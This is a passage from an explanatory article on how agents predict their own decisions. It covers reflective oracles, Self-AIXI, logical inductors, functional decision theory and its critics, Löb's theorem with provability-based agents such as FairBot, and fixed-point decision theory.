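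The condition is difficult to meet when learners have to predict each other. Suppose Ann has a list of strategies that Bob might be using, and works out her best response to her beliefs about them. If that response isn't on Bob's list of strategies for Ann, he can add it. But adding it changes his beliefs, and so may change his best response to one that isn't on Ann's list. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extending the lists one strategy at a time may never end. The players need a class of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

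Small classes like this exist. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the set of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, one of them is a best response. But this works for only one known game, and the players can consider only a very narrow range of behavior.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to build a much larger class of strategies, and Wyeth and colleagues later extended the work and corrected part of it. The class consists of every strategy that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can carry out. It includes all computable strategies. It also includes the best responses to suitable beliefs about the class, because finding one comes down to comparing expected utilities, which the oracle makes possible.

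The economist John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can have all of a certain set of attractive properties. One is that for any strategy that randomizes, the class must contain a deterministic strategy that only does things the random one was reasonably likely to do. The reflective class lacks this property because a variant of the contrary program violates it. In round *t*, this strategy queries the oracle for what the *t*-th program on a list of all programs would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, so each has at least one round in which it does something the contrary strategy would never do.

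The same construction lets a predictor belong to the class of things it can predict. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that this normally fails because the best predictor for a class of computable data sources is too hard to compute to be in that class. Adding a stronger deterministic oracle makes the class larger, but the best predictor for the larger class is again outside it. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is in the class, and so is any source whose behavior can be computed from the predictor's forecasts.

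Suppose, for example, that a source reads the probability p that the predictor assigns to the next bit being 1, then outputs 1 with probability 1 − p. If p is 80%, the source outputs 1 only 20% of the time. Because this source belongs to the class, the predictor's forecasts must converge to the source's actual probabilities, which requires p to converge to 1/2. The predictor therefore learns the source's behavior, even though that behavior depends on the predictor's forecasts.

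### Self-AIXI, an agent that forecasts itself instead of planning

AIXI, an idealized agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment it might be in and gives simpler ones more weight. It then searches all possible sequences of future actions and observations for the best plan. AIXI cannot be computed, but researchers use it as a standard for what an ideal agent would do.

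Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define a variant, called Self-AIXI, that doesn't search for a plan. It learns to predict its own acts, in the same way as it learns to predict its environment. It then chooses the act *a* that maximizes

*Q(h, a)*,

which is the total reward it expects if, after the history *h*, it does *a* now and its later acts follow its forecast of itself. Levi's restriction allows this, because the agent forecasts only its later choices. But the policy it is trying to forecast is one that uses those same forecasts, so the circle reappears over time.

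As a simplified example, suppose that every morning an agent can either take 4 units of reward or walk to a room with two buttons, one of which gives 10 units and the other nothing. A planner calculates that it would press the button that gives 10, so it walks to the room. Self-AIXI instead estimates how likely it is to press that button. If its estimate is 50%, the expected reward from walking is 5, which is more than 4, so it also walks to the room. Once there, it only has to compare the two buttons, so it presses the better one. This gives it evidence that it makes good choices in the room, so its forecast becomes more accurate and it comes to act as the planner would. In tests by Catt and colleagues, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI also did well, beating an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalling it in the other two.

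But if the agent had started by predicting only a 30% chance that it would press the right button, it would have valued the walk at only 3 and taken the 4 instead. It would never visit the room, so it would never learn that its forecast was too low. Every forecast it could check would be correct, yet it would get 6 units less each day than it could have. Kőszegi's listless person is in much the same position.

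Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. One, a "grain of truth" assumption, is that the policies Self-AIXI considers for itself include the one it actually follows. They leave open which interesting class of policies would satisfy this assumption.

The other assumption is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". The agent's forecast of its own rewards may fall short of the best it could achieve, and this shortfall must not grow by more than a limited factor if the agent takes an arbitrary act instead of one it would expect to take. The limit depends on how much the agent discounts future rewards. For example, if each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous step's, the factor must be below about 1.11. The pessimistic agent in the example fails this test. Over a single day, its shortfall is zero after it takes the 4, but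 7 after it walks to the room, where it expects 3 and could get 10. Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic cases.

Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing class, which consists of the policies a program can carry out with a reflective oracle. They prove that this class includes both a predictor that can learn any policy in the class and a Self-AIXI agent that uses this predictor. Their first version assumes that a program can calculate the agent's beliefs about its environment to any precision. Another version lets the environment use the oracle too, so that it can contain other agents of the same kind. In both versions, the agent may have to choose at random when its options are equally good, as the contrary program does.

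Wyeth and colleagues also correct the original Self-AIXI formula, which, read literally, does not update the agent's prediction of its own future behavior on the action it is considering. An agent deciding whether to skip a day's training would then ignore that skipping today suggests it will skip tomorrow. They note that this would make Self-AIXI follow a kind of causal decision theory for one step; with their correction, it follows evidential decision theory.

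They leave open whether the off-policy condition holds. They call it technical and slightly unnatural, and they say that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Their result therefore shows that a consistent self-predicting agent exists, but not that it acts well.

Meulemans and colleagues have since disproved the conjecture. They construct a computable environment, and a standard prior that favors simpler hypotheses, for which Self-AIXI never learns to choose the actions that are best by its own beliefs. The prior gives the truth a positive probability, so the failure isn't due to a missing grain of truth. Their construction uses "dogmatic" beliefs, which discourage an agent from ever trying the actions that would correct them. Planning two steps ahead would be enough in the example with the buttons, but no fixed number of steps is enough in general,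 because they can construct a similar environment for any number. They do get convergence for agents that plan further and further ahead over time.

### Reflective universal inductors

Meulemans and colleagues also propose the reflective universal inductor as an alternative to the reflective oracle. It is a predictor that averages the forecasts of every program in a large class, and those programs can consult an oracle about the predictor's forecasts. They can ask whether, after a given history, the predictor gives the next bit a probability above *p* of being 1, or of being 0. As before, the oracle may answer at random only if the probability is exactly *p*. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists, but they don't know whether there is only one for a given prior.

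A reflective oracle answers correctly about any named program immediately, whereas the inductor has to learn from what it observes. To illustrate the difference, suppose a program repeatedly checks whether the inductor's forecast probability that the program's next bit is 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Whenever the forecast is not 1/2, the program's output is certain and the forecast is wrong by more than 1/2. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that the forecasts converge to the program's actual probabilities, so the inductor must reach a forecast of exactly 1/2, and the oracle's answers must become closer and closer to a fair coin toss.

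Programs that get stuck forever can distort a reflective oracle's forecasts, but not the inductor's. The oracle has to assign these programs' missing probability to one output or the other, and it can do this arbitrarily, whereas the inductor leaves it out. This difference doesn't matter much if the real environment never gets stuck, because the forecasts converge either way.

In exchange, all the agents that use the oracle must have the same prior, whereas a reflective oracle can serve agents with different ones. A program can also make only a limited number of queries per bit of output. The agent can therefore compare its options only approximately and plan only a finite number of steps ahead, though it can increase both the accuracy and the number of steps over time.

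The agents in this framework use the same predictor for their own actions and for everything else, so their actions can be evidence about other agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, such an agent can cooperate because it expects the copy to do whatever it does. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents consider only what their actions would cause, so they defect. Both kinds of agent can predict themselves consistently, so consistent self-prediction doesn't determine whether an agent should follow causal or evidential decision theory.

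### Logical inductors

Neither kind of oracle is computable, but a related method of prediction is. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output, before anyone has proved or disproved them, and updates those probabilities every day. They developed it at MIRI, a research institute whose announcement, *New paper* (2016), describes it as computable though inefficient.

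The method treats each probability as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

A logical inductor can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, including paradoxical ones. One example is "On day *n*, the inductor gives this statement a probability below 50%", with a new version for each day. A probability of 40% would make the statement true, and 60% would make it false. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) reports that the inductor's probabilities for such statements converge to the threshold in the statement, which is 50% in this example.

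Trading pushes the price toward 50 cents. If the price stayed at 40 cents, the statement would be true every day, and a trader could keep buying for 40 cents and collecting a dollar. If it stayed at 60 cents, a trader could profit by selling. Traders can't exploit a price of 49.99 cents in the same way, even though the statement is true at that price, because the theory requires every trader's order to vary continuously with the price. Nobody can buy a lot at 49.99 cents and sell a lot at 50.01. This continuity requirement plays the same role for the inductor as random answers do for a reflective oracle. However, the statement is still definitely true or false each day, whereas the contrary program with a reflective oracle outputs 1 half of the time.

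Logical inductors also learn to estimate their own current probabilities accurately. For example, if an inductor assigns a statement a probability of 30%, it will eventually assign a probability near 100% to the claim that this probability is between 20% and 40%. If the probability is very close to 20% or 40%, the inductor can remain uncertain about whether it falls in that range.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result about an inductor's future beliefs. Even if the inductor now considers a statement unlikely, it gives the statement a probability of roughly 95% or more on the assumption that it will later be more than 95% sure of it. The inductor therefore expects its beliefs to change only for good reasons. This result shows that the inductor trusts its later beliefs, but it doesn't imply that its later choices will be good.

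This trust has an exception for paradoxes, such as a statement that says the inductor will give it a probability below 50% on a particular future day. Given that the future probability will be exactly 50%, the statement is false, so the inductor now gives it a very low probability. But given only that the future probability will be extremely close to 50%, the inductor now gives the statement a probability of about 50%, because it can't predict which side of 50% the future probability will be on.

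## How does functional decision theory treat predictions of the agent's own decision?

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017 as a rival to both causal and evidential decision theory. When an agent using the theory considers an act, it supposes both that it chooses the act and that anyone who worked out its choice in advance got the same answer. The agent therefore doesn't have to search for a prediction that stays correct after it responds to it. An agent with a reflective oracle does need such a prediction to exist, because it responds to what is in effect a prediction of itself.

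### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares describe two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If you see 7336 on one, you can be fairly sure the other shows it too, although neither affects the other. They need not share a history, since aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently and built one of them. The displays match because both calculators compute the same function, and each display depends on that function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

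Ordinary cause and effect is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down what her calculator shows, a different display would have led to a different note. A coincidence, such as the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both being pink, doesn't count, because buying a green one for Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

Newcomb's predictor resembles a second calculator because she works out what the agent's decision procedure will output. If her model of the agent is imperfect, her prediction still depends on that output, but less strongly. By contrast, the hidden illness that makes people avoid doctors influences a patient's choice but involves no prediction of it. A patient following functional decision theory therefore treats his chance of being ill as fixed while he compares his options.

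### The rule

Yudkowsky and Soares write both causal and functional decision theory with *do*, an operator that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for reasoning about causes. You draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, set one quantity by hand, and recalculate whatever lies downstream of it, leaving everything else alone. A causal theorist sets her own act in this way. She picks the act *a* that maximizes

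*E[V | do(Act = a), x]*,

where *V* is the utility she ends up with, *E* is the average over her uncertainty, and *x* is what she has observed. A functional decision theorist sets the output of her decision function:

*FDT(P, G, x)* = the act *a* that maximizes *E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]*.

Here *P* is her probabilities and *G* is the diagram, which now also has arrows from mathematical facts to the things that depend on them. The slogan in *Cheating Death in Damascus* is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

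The function appears on both sides of the equation, but this self-reference is harmless because *FDT(P, G, x)* on the right only names a quantity in the agent's diagram. The agent can use the name without knowing the quantity's value, and quining allows the diagram to contain the name.

In Newcomb's problem, the rule gives each act the same value as evidential decision theory does, so the agent takes only the opaque box. The calculation doesn't use her prediction of her own act. Once she has finished it, she can predict that she will take one box, so she is 99% sure that the opaque box is full. She still has no reason to take both, because to work out what would happen if she did, she would again set the function's output to "both", and the opaque box would probably be empty.

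An agent using functional decision theory compares *u(A, 1)* with *u(B, 0)* when it faces a perfect predictor. If it can also choose the probabilities of its actions, and the predictor responds to those probabilities, it maximizes *V(p)*. It therefore chooses the commitment optimum, which is *A* in the agreeing case and an even mix of *A* and *B* in the opposing case, whatever it expected beforehand.

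### Meeting Death with a different theory

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) applies the rule to the man who values his life at $1,000 and can flee for $1. He stays, because if his function outputs "stay", Death is in Damascus and the man gets $0, whereas if it outputs "go", Death is in Aleppo and the man gets −$1.

A causal decision theorist who tosses a nearly even coin gets about −0.50 on average. He won't settle on staying in Damascus, because he would then compare staying with escaping to Aleppo while Death waits in Damascus. A functional decision theorist doesn't make that comparison, because it requires imagining that Death predicted his decision wrongly.

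The difference is larger in a variation by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The journey is now free, and a stranger offers the man a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether he will buy the coin but not how it will land. With the coin he survives half the time, so buying it is worth 499, and without it he is certain to die. The functional theorist buys the coin, but a causal theorist turns it down. The causal theorist holds fixed the probability that Death is in Damascus, and whatever that probability is, at least one city then looks worth 500 or more.

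Levinstein and Soares add a case in which randomizing doesn't change the causal theorist's answer. The man can also climb Mount Olympus, where dying is worth 500 to him because he would get to talk with the gods, and surviving is worth −1. Wherever Death is, the man would survive in at least one of the cities, which is worth 1,000. The causal theorist therefore never climbs, and he dies in a city, which is worth nothing to him. The functional theorist reasons that he will meet Death wherever he goes, so he climbs and gets the 500.

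Evidential theorists give the same answers as functional theorists in all three problems, so these cases count against causal decision theory but don't favor functional over evidential decision theory. The two theories disagree in a problem where a homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor writes that he has sent this letter if and only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. An evidential theorist pays, because paying would indicate that the house has no termites. A functional theorist reasons that her decision affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites, so she doesn't pay.

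### Drawing the diagram

These answers depend on what the agent's diagram shows as depending on its decision. For example, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Levinstein and Soares suppose that being a psychopath is just a matter of how one would act in various circumstances. Setting Johnny's function to "press" then makes him a psychopath, so he doesn't press the button, and he decides this without the deliberation that ends at 10/99.

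But suppose the condition is a feature of the brain that affects people's actions in some other way. Levinstein and Soares discuss a similar case from Joyce, in which someone is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, which is worth −30. Of those without it, 10% shoot and always hit, which is worth 10. Not shooting is worth 0. In Joyce's version of causal decision theory, deliberation ends when the shooter thinks he is 25% likely to have the lesion, because shooting and not shooting then have equal expected value.

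A lesion can't change the output of a mathematical function, so a functional decision theorist has to say how else it could influence the shooting. In the version that Levinstein and Soares work out, some people shoot or hold fire automatically, whatever the function outputs. Among the people whose decision does matter, one in five has the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and the function outputs "shoot". Levinstein and Soares accept that other ways of specifying the case would give other answers.

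### Supposing that a function gives another output

The decision rule in functional decision theory takes a diagram of subjunctive dependence as given. Pearl explained how to build a causal diagram from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

The problem is hard because a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent's function outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call claims about what would follow from such a supposition logical counterfactuals, or counterpossibles. The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several ways to interpret the supposition about the sum. Addition might have an exception for this one pair of numbers, in which case 1 + 6288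 + 1047 would still be 7336, so the grouping of a sum would affect its result. Or the numeral 1048 might stand for some other number. Each interpretation has different consequences, and the supposition that a decision function has a different output is ambiguous in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem based its prediction on the function the agent actually uses. For the prediction to change too, the agent would have to suppose that its actual function behaves like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

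They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may be false, and an agent only needs to answer narrow questions about how a prediction would change. This is only partly reassuring, because a mathematician exploring an unsettled conjecture doesn't know which side is impossible, while an agent that has worked out its own choice knows that the alternatives are. A logical inductor can assign probabilities to claims about the agent's output before the agent has worked it out, but those probabilities don't determine what would have followed from an output the agent never gives.

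In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, objects that in ordinary mathematics everything follows from a false supposition. If the function outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "both" implies that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. If the agent added this supposition while staying confident in basic arithmetic, its beliefs would violate the laws of probability, because basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. Schwarz also asks whether the agent may hold fixed what its function outputs in other problems. If it may not, it might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

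### The five-and-ten problem

A simple program shows how false suppositions can lead to a bad choice. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It has a complete description of its own program and of the situation. It searches a very long list of proofs for one showing that taking the $5 brings some amount and taking the $10 brings a smaller amount. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

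Let *B* be the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0." Suppose the list contains a proof of *B*. The agent finds it and takes the $5. It gets 5, so the first half of *B* is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and formal logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. Therefore, if *B* is provable, *B* is true.

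That does not yet show that *B* is provable. The missing step is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, states that if any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if *B* is provable, then *B*", it can prove *B*. The argument in the last paragraph relies only on the agent's program and the rules of the problem, so the system can carry it out. A proof of *B* therefore exists. If the agent searches far enough, it finds that proof and takes the $5, which makes *B* true.

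The proof is short, even though the theorem sounds too strong to be right. Let *S* be the sentence "If *S* is provable, then *B*." Arithmetic can express such sentences by a method much like quining.

1. Suppose the system can prove *S*. It can also check that proof, and so prove that *S* is provable. Together these give it a proof of *B*. So if *S* is provable, *B* is provable.
2. By assumption, the system can prove that if *B* is provable, then *B* is true. So if *S* is provable, *B* is true.
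3. Step 2 is exactly what *S* states, so the system has now proved *S*.
4. Since *S* is provable, step 2 gives *B*.

The agent's logic is valid, but it mistakenly treats logical "if" statements as a guide to what the other act would have brought. It could equally well prove that taking the $10 brings 10, since any statement about what happens if it takes the $10 is true when it never does. The result resembles an agreeing case in which the agent is stuck with the worse of two self-consistent predictions, because it believes the $10 is worthless and so never takes it and tests that belief.

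An agent that assigns probabilities to its own actions can still have this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an evidential theorist who can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise do, and she would then need a check-up costing $1,000. If she almost always takes the $1, then a ray is responsible nearly every time she takes the $100. She therefore expects a net loss of $900 if she takes the $100, so she takes the $1, and her belief that she almost always does so is accurate. Causal and functional theorists treat the chance of a ray as fixed and take the $100.

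### Two repairs

One repair prevents the agent from proving what it will do. Before anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some act, and if it finds one, it takes that act immediately. Researchers call this the chicken rule. The rules of the five-and-ten problem make it provable that taking the $10 brings 10. A proof of *B*, according to which it brings 0, would therefore also yield a proof that the agent won't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, and arithmetic would have proved something false. As long as arithmetic proves only truths, there is no proof of *B*, and the agent never has to carry out the threat. (It must search for proofs about its own acts somewhat further than for other proofs.)

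The researcher Abram Demski, in a comment on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017), explains that the rule also helps evidential agents. An agent that has proved it won't take an act gives that act a probability of zero, so it can't condition on the act without dividing by zero. But the rule excludes only certainty, so it doesn't help the woman with the cosmic rays, who never gives the $100 a probability of zero.

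The other repair, which cousin_it describes, changes how the agent uses its proofs. It relies on provability logic, in which □ means "ordinary arithmetic can prove that". Let *A* stand for "the agent acts" and *O* for the outcome it wants. The simplest such agent satisfies

*A ↔ □(A → O)*,

so it acts if and only if it can prove that acting implies the outcome. If acting achieves the outcome, it acts. If only not acting achieves it, the agent would act only if arithmetic were contradictory, so it stays put and gets what it wants.

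Such an equation has a solution whenever every reference to the agent's own act is inside a claim about provability. No randomness is needed, even for a contrary agent. A program that acts exactly when it can find no proof that it will act does act, but the system whose proofs it searched can't prove this. The lack of a proof prevents a contradiction, as random answers do for a reflective oracle.

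When there are several acts and outcomes, the agent lists every provable statement of the form "if I take this act, I get this outcome", finds the one with the best outcome, and takes the act in that statement. In the five-and-ten problem, the list includes "if I take the $10, I get 10", and no outcome is better. The agent therefore picks an act that provably brings 10. Everything provable in arithmetic is true, so that act must be taking the $10. The agent may also be able to prove "if I take the $5, I get 10". As the researcher Benya Fallenstein pointed out to cousin_it, such misleading proofs can exist only when the agent gets the best possible outcome anyway.

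This agent chooses well without a correct account of what its rejected acts would have led to. But the method works only if every act provably leads to some outcome, and it needs either a device that recognizes every provable statement or a limit on its search for proofs. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent would have to prove what each act's expected utility is, which is often impractical. Demski suggests that it could prove lower bounds instead, though he notes that this doesn't use existing methods for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

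### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also lead agents to a good result. LaVictoire and colleagues study a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. An older solution, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, defects against an equivalent program written in another language. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

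Their alternative is a modal agent, a program whose act depends on which statements it can prove, so that provability logic can describe it. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. If arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also looks consistent. If it is provable that both cooperate, then each finds the proof and cooperates, and by Löb's theorem it follows that both do cooperate.

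A small change to the program reverses this. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. It looks more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default, but when it meets a copy of itself, the same argument proves that both defect. The statement that the program tries to prove therefore determines which of several correct predictions comes true, whereas with a reflective oracle nothing in an agent's code determined this.

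FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but not with the program that always cooperates. The additional proof requires a stronger system, one that assumes ordinary arithmetic is consistent. This is because FairBot defects against the program that always defects only because arithmetic can't prove that this program cooperates, and an inconsistent arithmetic could prove anything.

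### What makes two processes the same function?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill returns to the calculators. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the minus sign marks negative numbers there too, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum. If people there use it to mark positive numbers, the calculator computes the same function as ours in another notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which function it computes. He concludes that whether a predictor's simulation runs the same algorithm as the agent, and so whether the agent should take one box, depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

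A defender can reply that the theory requires dependence rather than identity. If our calculator had shown a different number, the foreign one would have too, however we read the minus sign. Similarly, a predictor can record "one box" as a 0 or a 1 without weakening the link to the agent's choice.

MacAskill expects any account of dependence to have the same problem, and his main argument for this is stronger than the one about minus signs. Most accounts of computation match physical states to the steps of an algorithm. With enough freedom in the matching, many physical systems count as running many different algorithms. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and the agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes along with its choice. Ruling this out requires restricting which matches count, and Levinstein and Soares concede that they have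 no full theory of when two functions are similar.

A predictor can also work without simulating the agent. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and a predictor bases its prediction on nationality. MacAskill argues that a functional decision theorist would then take both boxes, although the case for taking one never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Levinstein and Soares accept taking both boxes when the predictor relies on eye color. This seems right, because that predictor would have made the same prediction whatever this particular agent decided. But they also hold that any reliable prediction depends on the agent's algorithm, even if Death just looks up the man's name in an appointment book. So somewhere between these two cases, predictions must start to depend on the agent's algorithm.

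MacAskill argues that any such boundary makes the theory's advice implausibly sensitive, because a tiny physical change could reverse it by turning a mere correlation into a prediction. This objection is less worrying if dependence comes in degrees. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better whenever supposing that the agent does so raises the chance that the opaque box is full by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The advice still changes at that threshold, but every theory that compares expected utilities has such thresholds.

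Demski, replying to MacAskill, says the vagueness was partly deliberate, since the name was meant to cover a family of theories. He also thinks rival theories face the same difficulties once the agent is a computer program that can prove things about its own acts. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't supply the missing account. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog still complains that the theory is too underspecified to give any real recommendations.

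### When the agent can see what the predictor did

In the functional rule, the observations *x* are part of the function's input. They determine which output the agent considers, but the agent doesn't use them to rule out the cases in which it would have observed something else. It can therefore choose an act that is plainly bad in the situation it sees.

In MacAskill's example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, predicted that it would take the right box, and therefore put the bomb in the left one. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Under functional decision theory, the agent takes the left box. If its decision function outputs "left", the predictor almost certainly predicted that and left out the bomb.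 Even if the agent values its life at a billion dollars, outputting "left" has an expected cost of far less than a cent, while outputting "right" costs $100.

MacAskill thinks this violates a basic requirement that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best one. Schwarz raises the same objection about someone who could avoid ruin with a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under functional decision theory, this person should refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz replies that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for someone who already faces the demand.

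Demski replies that a decision problem should include how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across all the situations that can result. By that standard, agents who would take the left box do better, because almost all of them find no bomb in it and keep their $100. Another commenter notes that the answer depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the predictor never worked out what the agent would do on seeing one, so the agent should take the right box.

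The disagreement resembles the diner's case, in which the best plan differs from the best act at the table. Schwarz grants that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory may do better over a lifetime in a world like ours. But he would rather build an agent that follows causal decision theory and has different desires, such as one proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer. MacAskill would keep causal decision theory for judging acts and use it separately to decide what sort of agent to become.

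### Doing without impossible suppositions

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries to turn Schwarz's objection into a method. If everything follows from a false supposition, then supposing that the function gives an output it doesn't give should make it possible to prove that 0 = 1. An agent could discard every option that leads to such a proof, and functional decision theory would recommend the remaining option. The post expresses doubt that this will work, because the theory has no formal system yet and there is no general test for consistency. The method is also circular, because the function was supposed to produce its output by comparing the options, and this test can only identify an output that something else has already settled.

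Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A* in this problem." Such agents could exist, so the agent need not suppose that mathematics is different. A predictor who had studied the agent would have noticed the difference, which is enough to justify taking one box. But a twin on the far side of the universe would be unaffected, so the agent would lose its reason to cooperate with her.

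That loss may be welcome in another of Schwarz's examples. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the function's output were "no children", his father would have chosen the same and he would probably never have been born, so he has children and is miserable. If he supposed a change only in his own decision, his father's decision would stay the same. A reply to Schwarz on the forum LessWrong, *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, accepts the theory's original conclusion that he should have children and counts this as the winning choice.

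Demski prefers updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses a policy, a plan for every observation it might make. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to its initial beliefs. For a single agent in a fully specified game, this requires no impossible suppositions. For example, you can write Newcomb's problem as a program with a gap for the policy. The program runs the policy once to make the prediction, fills the box accordingly, runs the policy again to make the choice, and adds up the money. Putting "take one box" in the gap gives $1,000,000, and "take both" gives $1,000.

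Whoever writes that program must decide which parts of the world run the agent's policy before the calculation starts, so the question about the calculators comes up at that point. Demski also acknowledges that the simple version doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse, with each side holding to its intuitions, and proposes treating theories like functional decision theory as theories of commitment. On that reading, a functional theorist and a causal theorist can agree about every number in the bomb case and still give different answers, because they are answering different questions. The functional theorist is saying what a designer should build into an agent before the predictor examines it, while the causal theorist is saying what the agent should do if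 it is still free to choose when it sees the bomb.

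## If several self-predictions would come true, which should the agent adopt?

An agent using functional decision theory never has to choose among self-predictions, because it works out its act first and can predict it afterwards. Other agents need a correct prediction before they act, and more than one may be available. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives an extreme case, in which Bob is about to leap across a chasm. Confidence helps him so much that his chance of getting across always equals the chance he gives himself. He would therefore be right whether he was 20% or 90% confident.

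Requiring Bob's prediction to be correct therefore doesn't narrow his choice. It helps an agent in the agreeing case only a little more, since three predictions would come true there, and the best is worth three times as much as the worst. An agent that relies on a reflective oracle gets whichever of the three the oracle happens to have settled on. To do better, the agent or its designer needs a further rule. The obvious rule is to choose the best prediction, but the agent could also keep adjusting one prediction until it stops changing, or report a range of predictions without choosing one.

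### Choosing the best prediction

Kőszegi and Rabin's shopper follows the obvious rule when she picks her preferred personal equilibrium. Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, applies the same rule to all of an agent's beliefs. Abram Demski described it in November 2023 and credits many of the ideas to Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and other researchers.

A FixDT agent doesn't start with probabilities. It starts with a function *b*, which takes any probabilities *p* that the agent might adopt and returns the probabilities *b(p)* that it thinks would then be correct. For tomorrow's weather, *b* returns the same answer whatever *p* is. For Bob's leap, *b(p) = p*. The agent then has to satisfy two constraints:

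- The epistemic constraint is that *b(p) = p*, so the agent can't adopt probabilities that it thinks would be wrong once it had adopted them.
- The instrumental constraint is that, among the probabilities that pass this test, the agent adopts those with the highest expected utility.

Bob should therefore be certain that he will get across. Demski also requires *b* to be continuous, so that Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. Because *b* describes what the agent believes about the world's response, it can be continuous even if the actual response is not. Demski suggests treating continuity as a limit on how well the agent can know itself.

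FixDT treats an agent's acts as self-fulfilling beliefs. Suppose designers wire a robot's motor directly to the probability that the robot assigns to the motor turning on. The robot then turns the motor on by expecting it to turn on. It doesn't need a list of available acts, because an act is just a part of the world that responds to the robot's probabilities.

If the motor turns on with the probability the robot predicts, every prediction is self-consistent, and the robot can adopt whichever it likes best. This can leave it better off than an equilibrium choice would. In the opposing case, an agent whose actions followed its predictions in this way would adopt the even mix, which is the commitment optimum, and would have no later chance to switch to *B*.

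### Attractive and repulsive fixed points

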